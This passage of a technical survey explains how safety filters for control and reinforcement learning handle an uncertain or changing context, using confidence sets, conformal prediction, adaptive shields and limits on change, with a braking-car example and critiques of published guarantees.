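Here $\alpha$ is an error probability, not the barrier parameter of the previous section. If $A_\kappa(s)$ is the safe action set for context $\kappa$, the filter uses the intersection

$$A_Z(s) = \bigcap_{\kappa \in Z} A_\kappa(s).$$

Every action in $A_Z(s)$ is safe whenever the true context is in $Z$. An unsafe action can therefore pass only if $Z$ misses the true context, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

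An engineer can test the first requirement by measuring the true deceleration on many roads and counting how often $Z$ contained it, and can check the second by calculation. If the context is constant, the filter keeps the same $Z$ throughout, and some action is always safe for every context in $Z$, then the induction proof shows that the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A filter that calculates a new $Z$ at each step could miss the context each time, and the chances of a miss add up over the run.

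### How large the margin must be

Let $g(s,a,\kappa) \ge 0$ mean that action $a$ is safe in state $s$ and context $\kappa$. Suppose that $g$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the context, and that every context in $Z$ is within a distance $r$ of the estimate $\hat\kappa$. Then

$$g(s,a,\kappa) \ge g(s,a,\hat\kappa) - Lr \quad \text{for every } \kappa \in Z,$$

so the filter can check the estimated context alone, provided that it requires $g(s,a,\hat\kappa) \ge Lr$. The margin is the sensitivity of the constraint multiplied by the size of the set.

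The sensitivity has to be valid for the whole set. At 20 m/s, a reduction of 1 m/s² in the available deceleration lengthens the stopping distance by about 3 m if the car can brake at 8 m/s², but by about 8 m if it can brake at only 5 m/s². For an estimate of 8 m/s² with an error of up to 3 m/s², the possible calculations give very different results:

| Margin | Gap at which the car brakes | Result if the road allows 5 m/s² |
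|---|---|---|
| None | 25 m | Hits the obstacle at 12.2 m/s |
| Sensitivity at the estimate | 34.4 m | Hits the obstacle at 7.5 m/s |
| Exact worst case in $Z$ | 40 m | Stops just in time |
| Largest sensitivity in $Z$ | 49 m | Stops 9 m short |

The exact calculation is easy here because less grip is always worse, so the filter needs to check only the lower end of $Z$. The margin also depends on the state. At 10 m/s the exact margin shrinks from 15 m to 3.75 m, so slowing down reduces the effect of a poor estimate.

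### How a large set can leave no safe action

The intersection can be empty even if every context in $Z$ has a safe action of its own. Suppose the car must decelerate at 3 m/s² or more to avoid an obstacle, but at no more than 4 m/s² because a lorry is close behind. Its brakes may be up to 20% stronger or weaker than nominal. With the weakest brakes, the filter has to command at least 3.75 m/s², since 80% of that is 3 m/s². With the strongest brakes, it can command at most 3.33 m/s², so no command is safe in both cases. If the uncertainty were 10%, any command between 3.33 and 3.64 m/s² would work.

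A set that grows during the run can also remove the last safe action. If the car is 45 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and the filter lowers its worst-case deceleration from 5 to 3 m/s², the distance the car needs to stop rises from 40 m to 67 m. A set that only shrinks can't cause this problem, because an action that is safe for every context in a set is also safe for every context in a smaller set contained in it. As long as the context is constant, the filter can keep the set from growing by intersecting each new set with the previous ones. The guarantee then requires all the sets to contain the true context.

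Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, study the choice of margin for a tracked robot that estimates its position from camera images and motion sensors. The error is in the state rather than the context, but the trade-off is the same. Strict conditions can demand a lot of control effort or leave no permitted input, while with a small margin the guarantee covers only a larger set than the designer intended. Let $\sigma$ be the largest change in the robot's command that the estimation error can cause, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be the two parameters that set the margin. In the simplest version of their barrier condition, the state satisfies

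$$h \ge -\left(\frac{\max\{\sigma-\gamma_1,\,0\}}{2\gamma_2}\right)^2.$$

If $\gamma_1 \ge \sigma$, the robot stays in the original safe set. With $\sigma = 1$, $\gamma_1 = 0.6$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.5$, $h$ may fall to −0.16, so the robot may leave that set. Daş and colleagues choose the parameters during operation by sampling possible states near the estimate and calculating the command for each. This avoids unnecessary caution, but a finite sample may miss the state that would change the command most.

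### Ways to obtain the set

| Method | What the coverage of $Z$ depends on | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Physical bounds | Knowledge of materials, weather and hardware | The set is often large and does not shrink with data |
| Regression or Gaussian process | A model of the noise and of how smooth the unknown function is | The set is too small if the model is wrong |
| Statistical identification | A list of contexts that differ measurably | Similar contexts are hard to tell apart |
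| Conformal prediction | Test cases that are exchangeable with the new case | Coverage holds only on average over cases |

Repeated measurement is the simplest kind of regression. Suppose each brake test measures the available deceleration with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 m/s², and the average of $n$ independent tests is 5.8 m/s². The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence set is

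$$5.8 - \frac{1.64}{\sqrt n}.$$

The braking deceleration used for planning is about 5.0 m/s² after four tests and 5.4 m/s² after sixteen, so the planned stopping distance falls from 40 m to 37 m.

A Gaussian process extends this idea to unknown functions, such as the effect of an action on the next state. For each input, it predicts a mean and a standard deviation, which is small near past observations and larger elsewhere. The confidence set is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Goodall and Belardinelli model unknown nonlinear dynamics with a Gaussian process and derive a lower bound on the probability of safety. To choose the multiple, a designer typically assumes a bound on the unknown function's norm, which grows as the function becomes larger or less smooth. If the real function is rougher than assumed, for instance where grip changes abruptly at the edge of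 a wet patch, the set can be too narrow.

#### Identifying a context from a list

Some contexts are discrete, such as which of three loads a robot is carrying. Baumann and Schön (2024), in *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, identify them by combining a classifier with a physical test:

1. The classifier uses a measurement, such as a camera image, to estimate the probability of each context, with an error bound for each estimate.
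2. If the lower bound for one context exceeds a threshold $p_{\text{safe}}$, the algorithm accepts that context.
3. Otherwise the robot runs a policy that is safe in every context, with a test signal added, and records its motion.
4. The algorithm compares this recording with stored ones by their maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It accepts a context if the difference is below a threshold, or adds a new context to the list if none matches.

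Their theorem puts a lower limit on the chance that any one experiment stays safe:

$$p_{\text{safe}}\,(1-\delta_{\text{MMD}})\,(1-\delta_{\text{class}})\,(1-\delta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where the three $\delta$s are the failure probabilities of the physical test, the classifier's error bounds and the safe learning method.

Baumann and Schön tried the method on a rotating arm that balances a pole, with one of two weights or no weight attached to the pole. The physical test identified the context correctly every time it was needed, and the pole never fell. In a simulation of 1,000 experiments, a learner that ignored the context dropped the pole 55 times, while the new method never did. The simulation used $p_{\text{safe}} = 0.8$, so the theorem could guarantee no more than an 80% chance of success per experiment, which is compatible with 200 failures in the 1,000 experiments. The experiments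 are therefore much stronger evidence for the method's safety than the theorem.

The theorem also requires the squared discrepancy between any two contexts to exceed a threshold that shrinks with the number $r$ of nearly independent samples. For a similarity measure between 0 and 1 and $\delta_{\text{MMD}} = 0.01$, Baumann and Schön's formula gives a threshold of about $24/\sqrt r$. The squared discrepancy can't exceed 2, so no two contexts can meet the requirement with fewer than about 145 samples. On the real pendulum, they kept only every 50th measurement to make the samples nearly independent, so 145 samples take more than 7,000 measurements.

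### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction turns the past errors of any estimator into a set with a known probability of containing the true value. For the car, it works as follows:

1. Choose an error score, here the amount by which the estimate exceeded the true deceleration.
2. Calculate this score in $n$ test cases that played no part in building the estimator.
3. Sort the scores and take the $q$-th smallest, where $q = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The brackets mean rounding up. Call this score $\Gamma$.
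4. On a new road with estimate $\hat b$, let $Z$ contain every deceleration of at least $\hat b - \Gamma$.

With 99 test cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, $\Gamma$ is the 95th smallest score. If $\Gamma$ is 1.2 m/s² and the new estimate is 6.5 m/s², the filter uses $6.5 - 1.2 = 5.3$ m/s².

The method assumes that the $n$ old scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same values is equally likely. With $n = 99$, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties), so it is among the lowest 95 with probability 95%. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the estimator, although a poor estimator produces a large $\Gamma$.

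Independent cases from the same distribution are exchangeable, but summer tests and a winter drive are not. Consecutive moments of one drive are generally not exchangeable either, because each state depends on the one before. The filter itself can cause a further shift by taking the car into situations that were rare in the test data. Adaptive conformal prediction, which changes $\Gamma$ as new errors arrive, addresses some of these problems but gives a different kind of guarantee.

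Even when the scores are exchangeable, the 95% is an average over all roads. If 5% of roads are icy, the set could contain the true value on every other road and on none of the icy ones. The designer can calibrate separately for cold weather, but each group then needs at least 19 test cases for $\alpha = 5\%$, 49 for 2% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer cases, $q$ is larger than $n$, and the only valid set is the whole range of possible values.

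### An adaptive shield for hidden parameters

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal prediction with a model that infers the context during operation. Its simulated robots have hidden parameters, such as mass, friction and damping, that change between episodes but stay fixed within each one.

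The shield doesn't estimate these parameters directly. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of basis functions,

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The functions $g_i$ are neural networks that Kwon and colleagues train in advance on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. During operation, a least-squares calculation finds the weights $b_i$ that best fit the recent transitions. These weights summarize the context, and the policy receives them together with the state. The calculation is fast because there are only a few basis functions, and neither the policy nor the networks need retraining.

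#### The action test

When the robot is far enough from every hazard that no single action could cause a violation, the shield lets the policy act. Otherwise it follows these steps:

1. The policy proposes several candidate actions.
2. The model predicts the next state for each candidate.
3. The shield calculates the predicted distance to the nearest hazard and subtracts the required distance and a margin of $2\Gamma_t$, where $\Gamma_t$ is the conformal bound on the prediction error.
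4. It picks at random from the highest-scoring candidates with a positive score. If no score is positive, it takes the candidate with the highest score.

The margin is $2\Gamma_t$ because the predicted positions of the robot and of the hazard can each be wrong by up to $\Gamma_t$. If the robot must stay more than 0.5 m away and $\Gamma_t$ is 0.1 m, the predicted distance must exceed 0.7 m.

Kwon and colleagues usually predict only one or two steps ahead, because errors and computing time grow with the horizon. Like the rule in the first car example, the test can therefore approve an action that leads to a state with no safe action. A separate term in their theorem accounts for this possibility.

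#### The bound on violations

Let $\delta$ be the probability that the prediction error exceeds $\Gamma_t$, and $\epsilon_t$ the probability that the safe action set is empty at step $t$. If the set is not empty, the chance of a violation is at most $\delta$. If it is empty, the theorem assumes the worst, a certain violation. The total probability at step $t$ is then at most

$$\delta(1-\epsilon_t) + \epsilon_t = \delta + \epsilon_t(1-\delta).$$

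Averaging over a very long run gives the bound $\delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$ on the share of steps with a violation. In the appendix, Kwon and colleagues define $\bar\epsilon$ as the long-run average of $\epsilon_t$. They give no measured value for it, and the theorem says only that it lies between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 2\%$ and $\bar\epsilon = 10\%$, the bound is

$$0.02 + 0.10 \times 0.98 = 11.8\%,$$

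or an average of 118 violations per 1,000 steps. Most of it comes from the empty sets. If a safe action always exists, the bound falls to 2%, which still allows 20 violations per 1,000 steps.

The first term also needs more support than the conformal argument provides. An earlier version of the appendix argued that transitions within an episode are exchangeable because the hidden parameters stay fixed. Fixed parameters do not make the transitions exchangeable, since each state still depends on the previous one and the shield changes which actions the robot takes. The revised theorem instead assumes that the prediction error stays within $\Gamma_t$ with probability $1-\delta$. This probability is an average over all steps, so errors could be more frequent at the steps where the safe set is not empty. Allowing for this gives a bound of $\delta + \bar\epsilon$, or 12% in the example.

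#### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Kwon and colleagues tested the shield in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. Two types of robot, Point and Car, had to reach a goal, press a button, push an object or follow a circle while avoiding hazards or staying within a boundary. In each training episode, the simulator multiplied gravity, mass, inertia, friction and damping by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. The harder tests used factors from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and added two hazards to most tasks.

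The experiments compared the shield with six safe learning methods, which received the true hidden parameters as input. Each method trained for 2 million steps with three random seeds, and each trained policy ran for 100 test episodes. The shield had a target error probability of 2% and was combined with a training method that discourages actions with a high expected long-term cost.

Kwon and colleagues report that, in the harder tests, the combination came close to the best trade-off between reward and violations on all tasks. Two of the other methods also had few violations but earned less reward. The shield ran its full test at 7% to 29% of steps and increased computing time per episode by 5% to 45%.

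They also write that the combination consistently reduced violations during training. Their detailed results, which vary the number of candidate actions between 5 and 50, are less clear. The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation for the base learning method and the range for the combination:

| Robot and task | Base method | Shield with safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 2.50 | 1.96–2.34 |
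| Point, button | 1.69 | 1.58–2.43 |
| Point, push | 0.63 | 0.51–0.90 |
| Point, circle | 2.47 | 1.38–2.16 |
| Car, goal | 2.23 | 1.84–2.65 |
| Car, button | 1.89 | 1.52–1.99 |
| Car, push | 0.60 | 0.50–0.86 |
| Car, circle | 1.58 | 1.28–1.88 |

The combination had fewer violations than the base method in 19 of the 32 comparisons, and only two of the eight tasks improved at every setting. Kwon and colleagues attribute the lack of a pattern to large prediction errors and random sampling of candidates. With a different base method, violations on the Point circle task fell from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%. Safety training alone, at the same strength, reduced them to 2.2%, so the shield probably contributed little.

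Several violation rates in the table exceed 2%, the bound that would apply if a safe action always existed and prediction errors stayed within their limit 98% of the time. A rate of 2.65%, if it persisted in the long run, would mean that the set of safe actions was empty in at least 0.66% of steps or that prediction errors exceeded their limit more than 2% of the time. The results don't support a 2% guarantee, even though violations were rare on most tasks.

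### Before enough data has arrived

Kwon and colleagues' shield collects its calibration data during the first 100 steps of each episode and applies no conformal margin until then, so the guarantee doesn't cover the first tenth of a 1,000-step episode. With 100 scores and $\delta = 2\%$, the standard formula then sets $\Gamma$ to the second-largest score, so one or two unusual errors determine the margin.

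A designer who needs safety from the first step has to start with a set that can be chosen without data from the run. Baumann and Schön assume a starting policy that is safe in every context with high probability. They concede that this may seem a strong assumption, but note that the policy can perform as badly as necessary. For example, a mobile robot on an unknown surface could start by barely moving.

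If the starting set includes ice, the car that can see 40 m ahead is again limited to 11 m/s. Once data rule out braking deceleration below 3 m/s², it can drive at 15 m/s. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a shield that loosens in this way. The designer sets a total failure probability for the run, such as one in a million, and each statistical inference uses up part of it. If too little is left, the shield skips the inference and keeps its current bounds.

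That shield also restricts how a learned policy chooses data for an inference. The policy can use whether an observation is available and what state the machine was in when it made the observation, but not the observed value. Otherwise it could select only brake tests with good grip, and the resulting confidence set would be too optimistic. For a similar reason, the shield never reuses an observation in a later control cycle.

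### Contexts that the data cannot distinguish

More data doesn't always make the set smaller. If the car commands a deceleration $u$ on a road that allows at most $b$, the deceleration it observes is

$$\min(u,b).$$

A car that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² collects the same braking data on every road that allows at least 2 m/s². Even after 10,000 gentle stops, the road might still allow exactly 2 m/s², in which case the car needs 100 m to stop from 20 m/s. Ruling out any of these roads requires other information, such as weather data or an assumption in the model.

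Conformal prediction can hide this problem. A model calibrated on gentle braking may have very small errors and therefore a small $\Gamma$. When the filter orders an emergency stop, the situation is no longer exchangeable with the calibration data, and the error can be much larger. High accuracy in normal driving is therefore poor evidence that the filter can perform emergency stops safely.

The car can resolve the uncertainty with a deliberate test. Braking at 5 m/s² for half a second on an empty stretch of road slows the car by 2.5 m/s and shows whether it can brake that hard there. The test must be safe for every context still in $Z$, so the car can't wait until it approaches an obstacle. Baumann and Schön's test signal serves the same purpose, but running such a test before every experiment doubled the total time. Their classifier shortens this by making some of the tests unnecessary.

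### Margins based on the tracking error

Adaptive control can reduce the margin without identifying the context. The controller simulates a reference model, an idealised machine with known dynamics, and adjusts its own parameters so that the real machine follows the model. The difference between the two states is the tracking error $e$. If the reference model's distance from the unsafe region always exceeds the size of the current error, the real machine is safe too.

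Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, make the safety buffer proportional to this error. They use a Lyapunov function that adds the squared tracking error to the squared parameter error $\tilde\theta$, divided by an adaptation rate $\gamma$. This sum never increases, so if the tracking error starts at zero, then in the simplest case

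$$\|e(t)\| \le \frac{\|\tilde\theta(0)\|}{\sqrt\gamma}$$

at every later time. An initial parameter error of 2 and an adaptation rate of 4 give a limit of 1. The tracking error also tends to zero, and the buffer shrinks to a small value that the designer chooses.

This works even if the machine's movements are never enough to identify the true parameters. Several contexts may produce the same motion, but the controller only has to make the machine follow the reference. If a new manoeuvre exposes a remaining parameter error, the tracking error and the buffer grow again, but the limit still holds.

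The proof requires the safe set to be large compared with the initial uncertainty. In a narrow corridor, the real machine could be near the left wall while the reference model is near the right one. A command that moves one away from its wall would push the other into the opposite wall. With a possible tracking error of 1 m, the corridor has to be more than 1 m wide. Fisher and colleagues offer another design that doesn't have this requirement and also handles actuators of unknown strength. Both designs assume constant unknown parameters and a machine that is linear apart from a known type of nonlinear effect.

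Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy (2026), in *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties*, derive a margin that combines the tracking error with known limits on the parameter errors. It has the form

$$c_1\|e\| + c_2\|x\| + c_3\|r\|,$$

where $x$ is the machine's state, $r$ is the command to the reference model and the coefficients are constants. The first term vanishes as tracking improves. The other two remain, because they depend on the fixed limits that the designer set at the start. Perfect tracking therefore doesn't remove the whole margin. The designer must also show that a permitted command exists where the uncertainty about the actuators outweighs their effect on safety.

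They simulated a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, with errors in both its dynamics and its actuator strength as it flew around a spherical obstacle. Two filters that did not account for these errors let it collide. Two existing adaptive filters avoided the obstacle but produced oscillating paths, while the new filter's path was safe and smoother. This single simulated scenario illustrates the theorem but provides little evidence of how often its assumptions hold on real drones.

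In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on a real Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot. Their filter starts from an approximate model and becomes more conservative where the robot's behaviour departs from the model in ways that affect safety. The robot learned with little human intervention.

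## Setting a limit on how fast conditions may change

Even with an exact value for the road's grip, a filter can fail if the grip drops before the car has stopped. The proofs for the braking car assume that the available deceleration is constant during the manoeuvre, and most of the estimation methods assume a constant context. A guarantee for a changing road also needs an assumption about how much conditions can change. According to *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learning methods that enforce safety through cost limits typically assume that the environment is stationary or changes slowly. The form of this assumption determines whether a guarantee can cover every step or only an average.

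### Why some limit is necessary

Suppose a car reaches a fork and can't stop there because a lorry is close behind. Both roads are dry, and both lead to a stationary queue. In world A, the left road ices over just after the car has chosen. In world B, the right road does. The car observes the same things in both worlds before it chooses, so any controller turns left with the same probability $p$. It crashes with probability $p$ in world A and $1-p$ in world B. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, however good the sensors are, even though each world has a safe road.

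Repeated choices make this worse. If a coin toss decides which road ices over at each of ten forks, every controller has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through all ten. So for any given controller, there is some sequence of icy roads that it has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through.

A designer can avoid this result by assuming that roads don't ice over so quickly, which excludes both worlds. The designer can also avoid it if some action is safe in both worlds. Without the lorry, for instance, the car could stop at the fork and wait.

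A controller can stay safe under fast changes if it sees them before it acts. In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024), an adversary chooses a new context in every round, but the learner observes it before acting, and the rule that determines which actions are safe in each context never changes. The paper's algorithm satisfies the constraint in every round with high probability, however fast the context changes, but it needs an initial set of actions that are safe in every context.

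Noise can hide the difference between two cases even after the controller has acted. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, compares two cases in which the controller picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns more reward for higher numbers. In one case, the safe limit is always 0.5, but each measurement of the constraint is too high or too low by $\theta$. In the other, the measurements are exact, but the limit moves up or down by $\theta$ at random. The observations look the same in both cases, so the controller behaves the same way. Over $T$ rounds, either its expected loss of reward in the fixed case or its expected total violation in the moving case is at least $\theta T/3$. For $\theta = 0.3$ and 1,000 rounds, that is 100 units. Unlike at the fork, the controller here can avoid every violation by giving up reward, because 0 is always safe.

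### How much change the car must allow for

The designer has to limit the change over the whole period from the last accurate measurement until the car is safe. This period includes the time to detect a change, the time to respond and the time to stop. Suppose the car's braking capacity falls by at most $\rho$ per second, and the filter's estimate $\hat b$ is out of date by $\ell$ seconds. A car that decelerates at $b$ from speed $v$ needs $v/b$ seconds to stop, so the filter can rely on the value of $b$ that satisfies

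$$b = \hat b - \rho\left(\ell + \frac{v}{b}\right).$$

Suppose the estimated capacity is 8 m/s², it can fall by at most 0.2 m/s² per second, the lag is one second and the speed is 20 m/s. The equation gives $b \approx 7.25$ m/s² and a stopping time of 2.8 s. The required distance rises from 25 m to 27.6 m. This is slightly cautious, because the calculation uses the lowest capacity for the whole manoeuvre. If the capacity falls gradually from 7.8 m/s² while the car brakes, 26.2 m is enough.

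After a sudden drop to 3 m/s², the car needs 67 m to stop, so if it starts to brake 27.6 m from the obstacle, it hits it at about 15 m/s. Detecting the drop at once would not help, since the car would already be too close. No margin based on the slow rate covers this case.

The size of a drop matters more than how suddenly it happens. The margin of 2.6 m allows for a total drop of 0.75 m/s², so an instant drop of 0.7 m/s² does no harm. The designer can therefore limit the total drop over any 3.8 s period instead of the rate at each moment.

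If braking capacity can fall by more than about 1.2 m/s² per second, it could reach zero before a car at 20 m/s has stopped. No gap is then long enough to guarantee that the car stops in time, so the filter has to limit the speed.

Designers use several forms of the assumption, which support different guarantees:

| Form | Example for the car | Can it support safety at every step? |
|---|---|---|
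| Maximum rate | Capacity falls by at most 0.2 m/s² per second | Yes, if the margin covers the whole manoeuvre and a safe action remains |
| Total variation budget | All changes in the run add up to at most 5 m/s² | Only if the filter prepares for all the remaining change at once |
| Constant within an episode | The surface stays the same until the trip ends | Yes, if the start of each episode is safe in every possible context |
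| Predictable pattern | Grip falls at the bridge, as forecast | Yes, if the forecast error has a known limit at every step |

### Using a maximum rate

Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, prove that a learner can avoid violations in every round even though it sees each constraint only after acting. An action $x$ is safe in round $t$ if $g_t(x) \le 0$, and the value of $g$ changes by at most $\delta$ per round for every action. The learner picks an action that satisfies the previous constraint with a margin of $\delta$, so

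$$g_t(x_t) \le g_{t-1}(x_t) + \delta \le 0.$$

The learner also needs a known safe action for the first round, and in every round some action must satisfy $g_t(x) \le -G$ for a fixed positive $G$. This last condition ensures the stricter rule has a solution as long as $\delta \le G$. If the latest known constraint is $k$ rounds old, the learner needs a margin of $k\delta$ by the same reasoning. With $G = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the stricter rule is certain to have a solution only if the information is at most six rounds old.

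Steady change also has a lasting cost in performance. The bound that Hamoud and colleagues prove on the total loss, compared with the best safe action in each round, has the order

$$\sqrt{(V_f + V_g)\,T},$$

where $V_f$ and $V_g$ are the total changes in the objective and the constraint. If the constraint changes by $\delta$ in every round, $V_g = \delta T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. The average loss per round then need not shrink, however long the learner runs. Their actions also have no effect on later rounds. For the car, the designer would have to build the stopping distance into the constraint.

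#### Old measurements lose their value

A measurement says less about the present the older it is. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, build this into a method of Bayesian optimisation, which looks for a machine's best setting by testing one setting at a time and predicting the others. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, uses a limit $L$ on how much the safety function can change per step:

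1. Widen the old confidence interval for each setting by $L$ in both directions.
2. Intersect it with the interval that the latest data imply.
3. Keep only the settings whose lower bound stays safe after another change of $L$.

Suppose a setting's lower bound is 0.5 above the safety limit and $L = 0.1$. If no new data narrow the interval, the setting leaves the safe set after five steps. The theorem guarantees, with a chosen probability, that every setting in the safe set is safe at every step. If the set becomes empty, the algorithm stops, and a moving car would then need a fallback.

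In a simulated example, the setting from which the search started later became unsafe. SafeOpt, an older algorithm that does not account for change over time, kept classing it as safe, while TVSafeOpt stopped doing so. In a study of three gas compressors, the safe sets of TVSafeOpt contained 73.9% fewer violations than those of SafeOpt, but covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region. Some settings that TVSafeOpt classed as safe were still unsafe. Li and colleagues concede that limits such as $L$ are difficult to estimate in practice, and also offer a version that leaves them out of the safety test.

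A machine that moves between states needs a safe next state as well as a safe current one. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018) consider a rover near the lunar poles, where the light it needs for power and vision changes drastically. A place that is safe now may have no safe neighbour at the next step. Checking this exactly is circular, because the safe set at each step depends on the safe set at the next. They replace the next step's set with a smaller one that stays safe under the largest permitted change. This makes the rover less likely to get stuck, but doesn't guarantee that it won't later in the run. They explicitly exclude hazards that appear suddenly between steps.

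### Using a total variation budget

A variation budget limits the sum of all changes in the run:

$$\sum_{t} |\kappa_{t+1} - \kappa_t| \le V.$$

With a budget of 5 m/s², the car's braking capacity could fall by 0.05 m/s² in each of 100 steps, or from 8 to 3 m/s² in a single step. A filter that must be safe in both cases has to plan for a capacity of 3 m/s² from the start. The budget helps only after some of the change has happened. If the filter has measured a fall of 2 m/s², the capacity can fall by at most another 3 m/s².

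Most results that use variation budgets therefore limit total or average violations. In *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) study constrained decision processes whose rewards, safety requirements and dynamics all change between episodes. Their algorithm restarts at regular intervals, discarding its estimates so that old data can't distort them for long. With a million episodes and a variation budget of 8, it restarts about every 1,000 episodes. It also uses a slightly stricter requirement than the real one.

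Wei and colleagues prove "zero constraint violation", but they define the violation as the expected sum of the shortfalls over all episodes, so an episode that exceeds the requirement can cancel one that falls short. The theorem also assumes that every episode has a policy that meets the requirement with a margin, and that there are enough episodes. For ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a margin of 1, their formula requires more than $10^{55}$ episodes. Constants in such proofs are often very loose, and the algorithm may do well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't cover any run of realistic length.

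Aggarwal uses an alternating sequence to show how much the definition of violation matters. Let the constraint value be −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on, where positive values are violations:

| What the measure counts | Violation after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| The final total, if positive | 0 |
| The largest total over any stretch of consecutive steps | 1 |
| The sum of all positive values | 500 |

The middle measure suits a battery, because it equals the reserve needed to cover every period of overuse. Only the last measure is relevant for a car that must never crash. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) counts violations in this stricter way. Its bounds have one term that grows with $\sqrt{T}$ and another that grows with the amount of change, so the total violation may keep growing even if the average shrinks over time.

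#### When the environment is an opponent

Some guarantees on averages need no limit on change at all. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, let an opponent choose the conditions freely at each step, at the same time as the controller chooses its action. The controller must keep its long-run average cost at or below zero. In one of their games, the payoffs are:

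| Controller's action | Opponent picks option 1 | Opponent picks option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | Reward 1, cost −1 | Reward 1, cost 1 |
| Cautious | Reward 0, cost −1 | Reward −1, cost −1 |

The cautious action always has a cost of −1, so the controller can keep to the limit whatever the opponent does, but it can't also guarantee the best reward possible in hindsight. The opponent can pick option 2 until the controller's share of bold actions is at most three quarters, then pick option 1 for equally long. Always choosing the bold action would have earned 1 per step at an average cost of zero, while the controller has earned at most 7/8 per step. If that share never falls to three quarters, the opponent stays with option 2 and the average cost exceeds the limit.

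More generally, Mannor and colleagues show that the controller can meet the average limit if, for every mix of the opponent's choices, some mix of its own actions meets that limit. This condition is weaker than having a safe action at every step, and it gives a weaker guarantee, since the average converges to the permitted range but any single step may violate the limit. In *Cautious regret minimization* (2019), Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues respond to the negative result about rewards by comparing the controller with a less demanding benchmark, which must keep to the budget over shorter periods.

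A small variation budget also doesn't guarantee good performance when steps share a resource. *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (Liu, Jiang and Li, 2022) gives an example with 100 steps and enough resource to act in 50 of them. Each action earns 1 in the first half. In the second half it earns either 1.5 or 0.5, and the controller can't know which in advance. If the controller acts at least 25 times in the first half and the reward then rises, or acts fewer than 25 times and the reward then falls, it loses at least 12.5 units compared with the best plan, even though the reward changes only once, by 0.5.

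Liu and colleagues therefore also measure how far each step's conditions are from the average over the whole run. In the example, every step differs from the average by 0.25, which adds up to 25. The change in conditions reduces the controller's reward but doesn't force it over the resource limit, because it can always do nothing, which uses no resources.

### Constant episodes and predictable patterns

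If the context is constant within an episode, as the adaptive shield for robots with hidden parameters assumes, data from that episode stay valid throughout it. The context can change by any amount between episodes, as long as the machine is in a safe state and the filter discards its old set. This works for a delivery robot that changes its load only at the depot, but not for a car that drives from dry asphalt onto a wet bridge, because the episode would have to end at the edge of the bridge.

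Even small changes between episodes can have large effects. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* assumes that, from one episode to the next, the transition probabilities in each state change by at most $\varepsilon_P$ in total and the expected rewards by at most $\varepsilon_R$. A fixed policy's expected discounted reward then changes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R$$

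per episode, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$, $\varepsilon_P = 0.001$ and constant rewards, the limit is 9.9 units per episode. The total reward can only lie between −100 and 100, so after about 20 episodes the bound says nothing.

The paper's algorithm instead assumes that a policy's performance changes in a predictable pattern. It estimates how well the policy would have performed in past episodes, fits a smooth curve to these estimates and extends it into the future. It then uses the lower end of the forecast interval to decide whether a new policy is safe, meaning at least as good as a trusted one. The interval has the stated coverage only in the limit of infinitely many episodes, and only if performance follows a curve of the assumed type. Because the interval is for performance over whole episodes, it can't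 show that each step is safe.

A forecast can ensure safety at every step only if its error has a limit that always holds. The size of the change then matters less than the size of the error. Suppose a map shows that braking capacity falls from 8 to 3 m/s² at a bridge, and the forecast is never more than 0.5 m/s² too high. A car that plans for 2.5 m/s² needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s and can slow down before the bridge. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this idea by generating its constraints from a predicted context, so that the controller can avoid regions before they become unsafe. A wrong forecast would make these constraints wrong too.

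### Adaptive conformal inference

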